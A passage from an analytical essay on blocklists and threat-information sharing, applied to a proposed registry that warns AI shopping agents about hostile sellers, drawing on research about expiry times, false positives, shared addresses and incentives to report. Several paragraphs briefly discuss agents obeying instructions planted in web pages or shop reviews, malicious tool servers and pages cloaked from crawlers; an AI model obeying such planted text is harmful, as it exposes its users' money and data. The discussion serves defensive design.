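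Some feeds publish only new discoveries and let subscribers decide when entries expire. A subscriber who requests everything from the last 30 days in effect sets a 30-day limit. That limit can fail when a feed republishes old data. One feed of password guessers reposted its whole archive at the end of every month, so software that counted each appearance as a new sighting would never have dropped anything.

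If a list drops an address too early, the attacker using it can get back in, but if the list waits too long, it blocks the next holder of the address. The table shows what happens when a list drops every entry after a fixed period, assuming that attackers keep using each listed address until it passes to an innocent customer and that half of the addresses they still hold change hands every ten days.

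| Entry lasts | Share of the attackers' remaining time blocked | Average time the next holder is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19% | 0.3 days |
| 10 days | 50% | 2.8 days |
| 30 days | 88% | 17 days |
| 90 days | 99.8% | 76 days |

Under these invented conditions, extending the limit from 30 to 90 days blocks each attacker for less than two more days but blocks innocent customers for 58 more days.

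Renewing an entry after each new sighting lets a list use short expiry times without dropping active attackers. If an entry expires three days after the latest sighting, and the operator sees active attackers at least that often, the list can block an attacker for months but the next holder of the address for no more than three days. Spam traps suit this method because they keep receiving mail from addresses that other servers refuse. Agents would produce much less evidence about a listed seller, since those that heed the warning would stop dealing with it. The registry would need decoy agents to keep testing listed parties, or entries for active cheats would expire for lack of new reports.

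Phishing entries tend to outlast the attack. In the PhishTime experiments, no page left a browser blocklist until at least 29 days after the report. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, notes that defenders typically stop a phishing attack within a day of its listing. Lim and colleagues found an average of 11.5 days between detection and the end of a domain's registration. Three extra weeks on a list harm nobody if the domain is abandoned, but they could hurt a shop that has already removed an attacker's page from its website.

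### What automation could speed up

An agent that notices an attack can report it within seconds, and another agent can query the registry just before it pays. Automation could therefore remove most of the delay in reporting attacks and updating lists. Checking reports would still be slow unless a program could verify the evidence, and whether it could depends on the kind of attack.

The registry could check a report of an instruction planted in a web page by fetching the page and looking for the text. The attacker might show the registry's crawler a clean copy, so the report should include what the agent received and the settings it used, such as its browser and location. The registry could check a report of a malicious tool server by running the reported version in isolation and watching where it sends data. A report that a seller lied about having another buyer is much harder to check,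 because a transcript can prove that the seller made the claim but not that the buyer doesn't exist. Such reports would have to wait until a person investigates or similar complaints accumulate.

Software can also find related threats before anyone reports them. Mashood and Nabeel found that 78% of the attackers' domains belonged to groups of at least five that shared a registrar and registration date. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 addresses missing from the original data, and at least one security product on VirusTotal later flagged 80.5% of them. The paper treats the unflagged addresses as evidence of how well phishing sites hide, but some may have been innocent, and an operator couldn't have known which when deciding whether to list them.

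A registry could publish an unconfirmed report immediately and mark it as such. Agents could then continue with small purchases and hold large ones until the check was complete. Even without a provisional entry, an agent can protect itself by holding a payment for a time *w*, which reduces the delay that matters to it from *d* to *d* − *w*. In a ten-minute campaign with a one-hour listing delay, an agent that waited an hour before paying any unfamiliar seller would avoid the loss completely. Waiting works only if the registry learns of the attack in the meantime, from decoys or from agents that didn't wait.

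## How often do lists block the innocent?

A fast list still does harm if many of its entries are wrong. Measuring how many are wrong would require a complete record of who is hostile, which nobody has. Researchers instead count obvious mistakes or compare the list with another source that also contains errors.

### Entries that cannot be right

Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of IP addresses. They collected addresses that no feed should contain and counted how many appeared in each feed. If 20 of a feed's 1,000 entries are among these addresses, at least 2% of the feed is wrong. The other 980 entries may also include errors, so the method gives only a lower limit on the error rate.

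Some of the forbidden addresses were unroutable, meaning no network had announced a route to them in the week before they appeared in the feed. Nobody can hold a two-way connection from such an address, so attackers can't have used it to guess passwords. Of the 47 feeds, 33 had at least one unroutable address, and in 13 feeds they made up more than 1% of the entries. These entries block nobody, because nobody is using the addresses, but they suggest the operator skipped a simple check.

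Other errors could block popular websites. Li and colleagues also checked the feeds for addresses of about 12,000 websites that had stayed among the 25,000 most popular throughout the study, and found some in 21 feeds. One feed listed an address belonging to GitHub, where programmers share code, and another listed one belonging to Dropbox. A paid feed of malware servers, with over 200,000 entries, included 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. Criminals use these networks too, so those entries may have been based on real malware, but a firewall that blocks such an address also blocks every innocent site that uses it.

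One paid spam feed looks far worse than the rest, with 78.7% of its addresses unroutable. Li and colleagues think this was probably deliberate. Spamhaus, for example, publishes a list of address ranges that criminals control, even if they aren't currently using them, and an unroutable address is a correct entry on such a list. The paid feed's operator hadn't documented its policy, so outsiders couldn't be sure it had included unroutable addresses on purpose. The operator of a registry for agents would similarly have to define what an entry means before anyone could measure the registry's accuracy.

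Facebook's feed of 944,000 file hashes included over a thousand that belonged to known software. The known software listed across the feeds included versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. Malware can inject itself into a running program, so a victim may blame the program. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in a shop's customer reviews might likewise report the shop.

### Legitimate mail from listed senders

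In *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian tested four DNSBLs on just over a million emails, recorded on a university network of 7,000 machines during about ten days in June 2008. They used SpamAssassin, a program that adds up points for many signs of spam, to identify the legitimate messages, then checked whether the senders were on the lists.

| List | Share of legitimate messages with a listed sender | Share of legitimate senders on the list | Share of spam missed |
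|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

NJABL made few mistakes but caught almost no spam. SORBS, which closed in 2024, would have blocked almost a tenth of the university's legitimate mail. It listed six Gmail servers. Yahoo and AOL added the user's IP address to mail sent through their websites, so a blocklist could single out a spammer. Gmail did not, and Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be why SORBS listed its servers.

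The lists' error rates are higher when counted by sender than by message, because ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail and most of the mistakes involved senders of only a few messages. Spamhaus listed about one in 20 legitimate senders but affected only one in 170 legitimate messages. A registry for agents could likewise block many small shops while interfering with very few purchases.

SpamAssassin also made mistakes, missing about 5% of the spam in four mailboxes that people had sorted by hand. Spam made up about 80% of the university's mail, so at that rate roughly a fifth of the messages that SpamAssassin passed as legitimate would have been spam. Some of the messages that the lists seemed to block wrongly may therefore have been spam. But the lists rarely agreed about these messages, which suggests that many were real errors. The results also depended on SpamAssassin's spam threshold.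 Raising it from 5 points to 5.5 increased Spamhaus's apparent error rate from 0.6% to 4%.

### Shared and inherited addresses

An entry can be correct and still block innocent people, if they share the listed IP address with a spammer or receive it afterwards.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for both problems in 151 public blocklists. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If two or more programs with different identifiers answered from one address at the same time, multiple users were sharing it. To find inherited addresses, they used the logs of RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices in homes and offices. When a device's address changed about once a day, they assumed the surrounding block of 256 addresses was also changing hands.

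Over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, the lists contained 2.2 million addresses. At least 29,700 were shared, and about 22,700 were in blocks whose addresses were reassigned between users, or a little over 1% each. About 60% of the lists had at least one shared address, and 53% had at least one from a reassigned block. Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. Addresses in the reassigned blocks left the lists after three days on average, though some reused addresses stayed for all 44 days of the second observation period. The true numbers are probably much higher, because the method can't detect networks without a measuring device or people who don't use BitTorrent.

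Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators, of whom 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Of the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76% said that reassigned addresses made blocklists inaccurate, and 56% said the same of shared addresses. Operators evidently know about this problem, and many still use blocklists to block traffic.

IP addresses are now shared so widely that one blocklist entry can affect a large group. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of traffic from July 2025 at a large content delivery network. They looked for addresses whose traffic rose and fell in a smooth daily rhythm, which appears only when many people's habits average out. Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses fitted this pattern, but they produced 41% of IPv4 requests overall and 97% of traffic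 in Somalia. Each probably served at least 50 to 100 subscribers, and their share of traffic was growing.

The harm falls mostly on poorer countries, which came online later and received fewer addresses. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied shared addresses at the internet company Cloudflare. On average, bots sent 7% of the requests from an address shared by a provider's subscribers, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often, probably because many people's ordinary requests together look like the traffic of one very busy machine.

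Blocking only the worst offenders would still block innocent users. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues examined 45 million addresses that had abused six Google services during two weeks in April 2015. Of these, 62% also carried legitimate traffic, and the most abusive 1% were even more likely to. If Google had refused new accounts from addresses that its other services had reported, it would have turned away up to 16% of legitimate new users. Only 5% of the servers that hosted malware hosted nothing else.

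### Mistakes that users notice

The largest recent evidence comes from *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied complaints to a security company whose list of malicious domains controls firewalls at more than 65,000 organisations. Between 2019 and 2024, users reported 123,491 false positives, and the company's researchers accepted 98% of the reports.

The company accepts about 20,000 reports of wrongly flagged domains a year and flags about 1.6 million new domains a day, which is roughly one acknowledged mistake per 29,000 domains. The real error rate could be far higher, since the count includes only mistakes that somebody notices and reports. But some accepted reports concern domains that were malicious when the company flagged them. Many involved small businesses whose websites had been hacked but were clean again by the time of the complaint.

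Half of the reports arrived more than 120 days after detection. A new registry would therefore look more accurate in its first few months than it was. Almost 98% of the domains received only one report, so an operator that waited for several complaints before investigating would miss nearly all of its mistakes.

### Why most listed parties could be innocent

Even with a very low error rate, a registry can list more innocent parties than hostile ones if hostile parties are rare. Suppose agents deal with 1 million parties, of which 0.1% are hostile. The registry lists 60% of the 1,000 hostile parties and 0.1% of the 999,000 innocent ones. It therefore blocks 600 hostile parties and 999 innocent ones, so about 62% of the parties it blocks are innocent.

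In general, if *p* is the share of parties that are hostile, *c* the registry's coverage and *f* the share of innocent parties that it lists, the innocent share of its entries is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*)

The table keeps coverage at 60% and wrongful listings at 0.1%, and changes only how common hostile parties are.

| Hostile share of all parties | Hostile parties listed | Innocent parties listed | Innocent share of entries |
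|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 62% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 990 | 14% |
| 80% | 480,000 | 200 | 0.04% |

The last row resembles email. On the university network, where 80% of messages were spam, Spamhaus caught 64% of the spam and wrongly listed the senders of 0.6% of the legitimate messages. About one in 400 of the messages it would have blocked was legitimate. If a registry had the same two rates in a market where 0.1% of parties are hostile, 90% of the parties it listed would be innocent. Email blocklists therefore have a good record in large part because so much email is spam.

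Nobody knows the right value of *p* for agents. Hostile parties may seek agents out, as spammers seek out inboxes, and would then make up a larger share of encounters than of parties. But if *p* is near 0.1%, keeping innocent parties to at most 10% of a registry's entries would mean wrongly listing no more than about one innocent party in 15,000.

### What it costs to make fewer mistakes

An operator can require several reports before it lists anyone. If 1% of exploited agents report the party responsible, a party that stops after 100 victims has a 63% chance of being listed when one report is enough, and an 8% chance when three are required. On average, the third report comes from the 300th victim.

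A threshold set at a fixed number of reports is also unfair to large businesses. If one honest transaction in 10,000 leads to a mistaken report, a shop with 100,000 transactions can expect ten such reports and will almost certainly pass the threshold. A threshold based on the share of transactions that lead to reports would be fairer. To calculate that share, the registry could estimate the number of transactions from how often agents look the shop up.

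A strict threshold of this kind can still remove most of a list's value. Thomas and colleagues found that 43% of fake Google accounts came from addresses that had failed at least half of their CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Only 10% came from addresses that had failed more than 90% of theirs.

A filter that scores a listing as one piece of evidence among several can flag less legitimate mail while missing less additional spam than one that blocks on a listing alone. In one hand-sorted mailbox of about 14,000 messages, raising SpamAssassin's threshold from 4 points to 6 cut the share of legitimate mail it flagged from 1.14% to 0.25%, while the share of spam it missed rose from 4.2% to 6.1%.

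The same approach would help an agent interpret a listing. In the example with 1 million parties, a hostile party is 600 times as likely to be listed as an innocent one (60% against 0.1%). A listing therefore multiplies the odds that a party is hostile by 600, from 1:999 to about 0.6:1, which is a probability of 38%. That is a good reason to stop a bank transfer, but for a $20 purchase the agent might look for more evidence first. Suppose the seller's account is a day old, and that accounts this new are ten times as common among hostile parties as among innocent ones, whether listed or not. The probability then rises to 86%. However, an agent that insists on a second sign will deal with any listed cheat that doesn't show one.

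For mail from reused addresses, Ramanathan and colleagues suggest greylisting, a response between accepting and refusing. The receiving server asks the sender to try again later, which a proper mail server does and much spam software doesn't. Mail from innocent senders is delayed but gets through. Against a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline, however, the researchers would block every listed address and accept the harm to innocent users.

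Another remedy is to act only when several lists agree. Sinha and colleagues measured overlaps that show how this would have worked with Spamhaus, SpamCop and SORBS.

| Reject a message if its sender is on | Spam caught | Legitimate mail rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three lists | 79% | 11.4% |
| At least two | 64% | 1.0% |
| All three | 21% | Almost none |
| Spamhaus, whatever the others say | 64% | 0.6% |

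Requiring two lists to agree removed more than 90% of the errors and reduced the spam caught by less than a fifth. But Spamhaus alone caught as much spam with fewer errors, so using one good list was better than combining lists that included a poor one.

Requiring lists to agree discards far more matches when the lists barely overlap. Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, compared three free lists of malicious domains with a week of real lookups on a research and education network. Users had looked up 3,140 names that were on at least one list, but only 30 that were on two, so a rule that required agreement would have ignored 99% of the matches. The lists also generally included no reasons for their entries, and one blocked a popular domain that the maintainers of another deliberately kept unblocked.

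Agreement between lists is not always independent confirmation, because one list may have copied another's mistake. Liu and colleagues suspect that the security company's verdicts spread to other feeds.

Allowlists exempt parties that an operator considers safe, usually popular websites. Liu and colleagues found that several lists of the most popular sites combined included at most 38% of the domains in their false-positive reports. About half of the domains did not rank among the top 5 million. Extending the exemption that far would also protect many malicious sites. Exempting a popular service can also protect criminals. Attackers host pages on the popular website builder Weebly, for example.

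A more selective method is to search for evidence that a flagged party is genuine. Liu and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to look for websites that vouch for a domain, and accepts the evidence only if a chain of trusted sources leads back to a government body. In two months it found such evidence for 6,571 of 15 million flagged domains. The company's researchers agreed that 4,338 were false positives, and another 2,051 were genuine sites that attackers had compromised. The remaining 182 were errors, mainly because the model had hallucinated. The method only slightly reduces the blocklist's coverage, but it can't help a new shop that no trusted source has mentioned. In a test on known false positives, the tool missed 31%.

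### One entry, many agents

Counterparties that are AI agents will often share identifiers. Thousands of sellers' agents might run on one hosting platform and reach the internet through the same few IP addresses. If one agent cheats and the registry lists its address, every other agent using that address looks hostile too. Cloudflare compares blocking by IP address to issuing a search warrant for a street address regardless of whether it is a house or a high-rise. If a platform doesn't reveal which customer sent a message, the registry can list only the whole platform or nothing, as with a blocklist and Gmail.

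Many innocent agents will also share a model with a hostile one. If the registry recognised hostile agents by their style of writing or negotiating, it could easily list every agent built on the same model.

Shared models could also make the reports less reliable. If one agent mistakes a legitimate page for an attack, other copies of its model may make the same mistake. Ten matching reports might then be little better evidence than one, as with the forecasting agents, so a registry that required ten should at least check that they came from different models.

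A wrong entry could also take effect everywhere at once. Mail administrators choose different lists and settings, so a listed sender can usually still reach some recipients. If the developer of a popular shopping agent made refusal the default, a wrongly listed shop would lose all of that agent's users within minutes. Unlike the sender of a rejected email, the shop might not find out why, because an agent that avoids a shop buys elsewhere. Unless the registry notified the shop, the owner would see only a fall in sales and wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

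## Who contributes reports, and who only uses them?

When a company reports an attacker, other companies get most of the benefit, but its own staff have to write up the evidence. The report may also reveal a breach or a weakness in the company's defences.

Suppose two firms have each discovered a different attacker. A firm that reports its attacker loses 2 in effort and exposure, and the other firm gains 5. The table shows what each firm gains or loses.

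| | B reports | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 5 |
| A keeps quiet | A: 5, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by not reporting. The same is true of B, so neither reports and both get 0, although each would get 3 if both reported. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can have a reason to report. If each stops reporting for good once the other does, a firm that withholds a report saves 2 now but loses 3 in every later round. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 40%, which is the cost of a report divided by its benefit (2/5). But this works only if a firm can tell when the other is withholding reports. A firm that reports nothing may have found nothing, and in a group of thousands hardly anyone would notice its silence.

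### Two models of sharing

Shared information also affects how much firms spend on their own security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose their spending *x* to minimise

*PL* + *x*

where *L* is the loss from a breach and *P* is its probability. *P* falls when the firm spends more, and also when its partner shares more of what its own spending has taught it.

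In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $100,000 on security without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each then spends *x* = 100,000 − 0.5*x*, or about $67,000, and gets the other $33,000 worth of security from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost.

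If A now stops sharing, B has to spend the full $100,000. A still receives half of what B learns, so A needs to spend only $50,000. Here is each firm's spending in thousands of dollars, according to the model's formula:

| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A shares half | A: 67, B: 67 | A: 100, B: 50 |
| A shares nothing | A: 50, B: 100 | A: 100, B: 100 |

In Gordon and colleagues' model, reports cost nothing to write and embarrass nobody, but each firm still has a reason to withhold them. When a firm shares less, its partner spends more on security, and the firm benefits from that spending. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing if they are free to choose.

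If someone could enforce sharing, each firm's total cost (its spending plus its expected losses) would always fall, but its security might not improve. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so much that its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%.

Gordon and colleagues propose that a sharing organisation charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under ideal sharing. A member that withheld a warning would then pay for the breach it could have prevented. However, the organisation would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk, and the operator of a registry for AI agents could do neither.

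Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model two firms, A and B, that sell competing products to customers who care about security. When A shares information, customers trust B's product more, so B can raise its price, which eases the pressure on A to keep its own price low. A weighs that gain against what they call leakage costs, the customers it may lose if its security problems become public. In the model, each firm shares some of its information but never all of it, and one firm's sharing encourages the other to share more and invest more in security.

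Shared reports do sometimes leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, of passing the firm's reports of software flaws to potential competitors, and cut ties with it. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT and published the details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software.

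The two papers disagree because Gordon and colleagues leave customers out. In their model, shared information only replaces spending. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing can also make customers more willing to buy. Without that effect, their firms share nothing either. Their firms also have less reason to share if the cost of security rises with each sale, because the information then helps a competitor cut its prices.

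Neither paper tests its model on data. Gordon and colleagues do cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% said it notified nobody. This fits their model, but ISACs were only a few years old at the time, and many companies may not have belonged to one.

Developers of AI agents have a reason to share reports if news of exploited agents puts customers off agents altogether, because every developer then gains when its competitors' agents become safer. But if customers switch to the developer with the best record, each developer does better by keeping its warnings to itself.

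### Phishing sites that the wrong company knew about

Banks hire take-down companies to get phishing sites removed. Each company collects its own feed of suspicious web addresses, and in 2008 the companies generally kept these feeds private. If company A found a site that imitated a client of company B, A had no reason to act and B might never learn that the site existed.

*The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) measured the effect using six months of feeds from several sources, including two take-down companies. Moore and Clayton received both companies' feeds, so they could identify the sites that the responsible company had missed and record how long each stayed online. According to a summary on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper (*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*), a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible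 company never learned of it, and two days longer on average if the company learned of it late.

A second 2008 paper, Moore and Clayton's *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found a similar gap for an online business with two well-known brands. Among phishing sites on free web hosts in January 2008, the 240 that the business knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and the 155 that it missed lasted 114.7 hours. The median for the missed sites was 29 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounts for much of the difference. Some of those sites may also have been better hidden, which would have kept them online longer in any case.

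A report achieves little unless it reaches someone with a strong reason to act. The same paper found that websites with child sexual abuse images stayed up for 30 days on average, even though such images are illegal almost everywhere. Hotlines passed reports about foreign sites to the authorities or a partner hotline in the host country, and nobody in that chain was losing money while the site stayed up, as a bank does from a phishing site.

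Moore and Clayton estimated that the failure to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk, counting only the two companies' feeds. They used what they called a rough and ready model, which estimates victims and dollars from the extra hours a site stays online. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers urge anti-phishing companies to share data* (2008) presented the figure as money lost rather than money at risk.

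Nearly all of this risk fell on one company's clients. Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, gives the totals for six months:

| | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Money at risk with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Difference | $163 million | $3.5 million |

Clayton suggests that B may have had a better feed, but also that A's banks were larger and that companies miss a higher proportion of the sites that imitate large banks. Either way, a company in B's position has little to gain from a free exchange.

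### A finder's fee

Moore and Clayton urged the companies to share their unverified feeds with one another. Each company would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients and do the expensive work of checking and removing them. This arrangement would suit a registry too, because the recipient with money at stake would do the checking.

The companies accepted that sharing would speed up the removal of phishing sites but wanted compensation. Eric Olson, a vice president of the take-down company Cyveillance, objected that finding the sites takes heavy investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give their results to weaker competitors, they would move into other products and leave the banks with the least competent suppliers.

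Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposes a members' club in which companies that receive more than they give pay the others. A trusted third party would combine the feeds, mark the source and time of each entry, and distribute the result immediately. An auditor would later count how many useful sites each company had received from the others.

Suppose 500 sites imitate company A's client and another 500 imitate company B's. A finds 400 of the sites imitating its client, and B supplies the other 100. B finds 300 of the sites imitating its own client, and A supplies the other 200. B has received 100 more useful sites than it has given, so it pays A a finder's fee for each of those 100. A company can then profit from investing in detection even though its competitors see the results.

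Fees also give companies a reason to cheat. A company could copy an address from the shared feed and claim to have found it independently. The proposed defence is to plant a few fake addresses in the feed, since nobody could honestly rediscover those. Readers of the blog described other tricks, such as creating phishing sites to "find" them, or submitting every address that appears in any email. A registry that paid for reports about hostile sellers would face the same tricks.

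Some companies couldn't have joined. A commenter from PhishLabs, another take-down company, said that such companies often got their data from internet providers under contracts that forbade passing it on. The commenter thought sharing after a delay would be workable. Tyler Moore, one of the researchers, had already told another reader that a delay would undermine the value of sharing, and the early arrival of phishing victims supports his view.

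Moore also thought Olson's prediction of an exodus was exaggerated, citing other research on free-riding in security. Nobody tested the prediction, because the companies didn't adopt the scheme. Threatpost later quoted the researchers complaining that the companies still refused to share, despite proposals that addressed their competitive concerns.

Antivirus companies compete just as hard, yet they have exchanged samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. A plausible reason is that they sell software that recognises the code, and samples are only raw material for it, whereas knowing about sites that others have missed is a large part of a take-down company's product. Olson rejected the comparison with antivirus companies. If the difference in products does explain the difference in sharing, developers who sell agents should find sharing easier than security companies that sell lists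 of hostile sellers.

### Four thousand volunteers

In March 2020 Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at Sophos, founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to fight criminals who were exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join its online workspace, and anyone could download its blocklist for free. The coalition had over 4,000 members within three months, and by May more than 60,000 IP addresses had fetched the list. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied how well the coalition worked.

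Only 47 of the 738 users the coalition admitted to its sharing group on AlienVault OTX submitted any indicators, and ten of those 47 made 90% of the contributions. The two most active submitted on a fixed schedule and said they drew on newly registered domains and public logs of website certificates. Submissions to the volunteer project PhishTank were also concentrated, though less so, with the top ten contributors making about 70% of them.

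Only 5.14% of the domains that users submitted to the group reached the coalition's blocklist, and they made up 1.23% of its entries. Most of the other entries came from security companies. At first volunteers checked submissions by hand, but the coalition soon automated the work with VirusTotal. It listed a domain if at least ten of VirusTotal's 84 scanners flagged it and dropped the domain if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review domains flagged by four to nine scanners but probably couldn't keep up.

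The coalition's threshold of ten scanners was strict, because only 23 scanners detected more than 5% of the listed domains. A newly discovered domain would rarely qualify. Bouwman and colleagues searched a database of DNS traffic for names that contained pandemic-related words. Scanners had flagged thousands of these names, but only 610 met the threshold, and the coalition's list had missed 75 of those.

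As a result, the list drifted from its purpose. While volunteers did the checking, up to 73% of the entries contained pandemic-related words. Over the whole study, only 1,229 of 46,832 domains (2.6%) contained such words, fewer than contained "whatsapp". Some domains with neutral names may also have hosted pandemic scams, so 2.6% is a minimum.

The researchers then checked whether existing defences had acted before the coalition listed a domain. They counted a domain as already known if a registry or registrar had suspended it, or if Google's blocklist for browsers contained it.

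| Domains on the coalition's list | Already known to existing defences | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| Pandemic-related domains | 25.1% | 74.9% |

The coalition therefore added the most on its original subject, the pandemic, where it listed roughly 920 domains that these defences hadn't yet acted against. Several scanners had already detected nearly all of these domains, because the coalition required that before listing them, but a detection by one company's scanner doesn't protect another company's customers. Quad9, a free DNS service that blocks malicious domains, was at one point blocking only 30% of the list, but blocked almost all of it after adopting the list in May 2020.

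The thousands of coalition members who submitted no reports did little direct harm. The coalition's vetting rule did more, because it discarded 95% of what the active members submitted. Nobody knows how much of the discarded material was useful. A contributor who submits newly registered domains on a schedule will include many innocent ones, and a looser rule would have let those through.

Openness may also have reduced contributions. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that some members held back sensitive indicators because they didn't trust thousands of strangers, or feared that other firms would use the data commercially. In June the coalition introduced a bot that let ordinary members vet submissions, but activity had peaked within two weeks of the coalition's launch and most volunteers had already stopped taking part. The list stopped changing in December 2020.

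### A free government service

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the 2015 law that protects sharers required the government to set up. Companies and public agencies that connect to AIS receive indicators automatically and can send their own.

Most participants only receive indicators. In 2018, 3% of those who got indicators from AIS uploaded any, according to an SC Magazine report on an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. The office called the shortage of contributors the primary impediment to better information. DHS OIG (2020) found that AIS had gained participants and carried more indicators since its launch in 2016, but had made limited progress on their quality.

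Adding recipients did not solve the problem. DHS OIG (2022) reported that the number of AIS participants from outside the federal government grew by 13% in 2019 and 2020, again with little improvement in quality. The Record reported that total participation then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* notes that CISA blamed this partly on a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. Like the COVID-19 coalition, AIS depended on very few contributors.

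The future of AIS is uncertain. In September 2025, days before the 2015 law first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for continuing the service. Congress has since extended the law only for short periods, so companies have little reason to invest in connecting to AIS.

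### Who pays, and whom each remedy excludes

The Cyber Threat Alliance makes contribution a condition of membership. Its members, 33 firms when Bouwman and colleagues wrote, share reports and indicators with one another before publishing them. The rule deals with free-riding by excluding anyone with too little to offer, including most small companies and nearly all individuals. A shop owner who uses one purchasing agent might encounter a hostile seller once a year, too rarely to meet a monthly quota. Quotas also encourage members to send whatever they have, so someone must check that contributions are useful.

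Other arrangements exclude different people and do different things for the supply of reports.

| Who bears the cost | Example | Whom it excludes | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, through contributions | Cyber Threat Alliance | Anyone with little to report | Rewards reports, including poor ones unless somebody checks them |
| Subscribers | Commercial threat intelligence | Anyone who can't afford the fee | Funds the vendor's own research, but subscribers may not pass on the results |
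| Taxpayers | Automated Indicator Sharing | Nobody able to process the data, until the funding stops | Gives recipients no reason to contribute |
| Large users | Spamhaus | Organisations too big for the free service and too poor for the paid one | Pays for investigators and spam traps, so the list depends less on reports |
| Members who receive more than they give | Moore and Clayton's proposed club | Companies that can neither find threats nor pay | Rewards only reports that another member needed |

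Charging large users while letting small ones in free looks like the best fit for a registry. Small users who never file a report still help the operator through their lookups, though they give up some privacy. The fees also let the operator hire investigators and run decoy agents, whose evidence doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. But a few large customers may provide most of the income, and an operator may hesitate to list a party that one of them owns.

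Public money would make more sense for particular tasks than for the whole registry. A government could pay for decoys or for handling appeals, which benefit everyone but which no single developer has much reason to fund. AIS suggests that a free channel for sharing reports will receive few of them.

### What automation changes

An AI agent can write a report in seconds, so reporting takes almost none of the effort that discourages people from doing it. Suppose 20% of exploited agents notice the attack, but only 5% of those report it. Then 1% of victims report, and the first report comes from the hundredth victim on average. If the developer made reporting automatic, 20% of victims would report, and the first report would come from the fifth victim on average.

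Verifying reports would still be expensive. If a registry received 10,000 reports a day and a person needed 15 minutes to check each one, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. If software could settle 95% of the reports, the rest would still occupy about 16 people. Many of these would be reports of lies by sellers, which software can seldom check. The operator could save money by accepting only reports that existing security products confirm, but the COVID-19 coalition tried this and lost many of the reports that might have been new.

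Automation makes false reports as easy to file as true ones. A seller could have its agents file thousands of complaints about a competitor. Rewarding members for the number of reports they file would encourage this abuse, so the registry should give credit only for reports that it has confirmed and that nobody else made first.

Disclosure also remains risky. An agent may need to send only a web address and the text it found there to report a planted instruction, but to show that a seller lied, it would have to send the conversation, which could reveal what the user wanted to buy and the most they were willing to pay. A report also reveals that a particular model fell for a trick, and anyone who can read the registry could try the same trick on other copies of that model. The reporter could leave out the model's name, but recipients would then find it harder to judge whether their own agents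 were at risk.

Developers might agree to bear these risks if they expected enough in return. In the earlier example, an attacker takes $20 from each of 1,000 agents. If one developer runs 300 of them and uses a private list to alert the other 299 after the first is exploited, it saves its users up to $5,980. Sharing the warning would save the users of the other 700 agents up to $14,000, but none of that money would go to the developer or its users. Automatic reporting could therefore solve the free-rider problem within each company but not between companies. The take-down companies were in a similar position, since each knew about sites that its competitors needed to remove.

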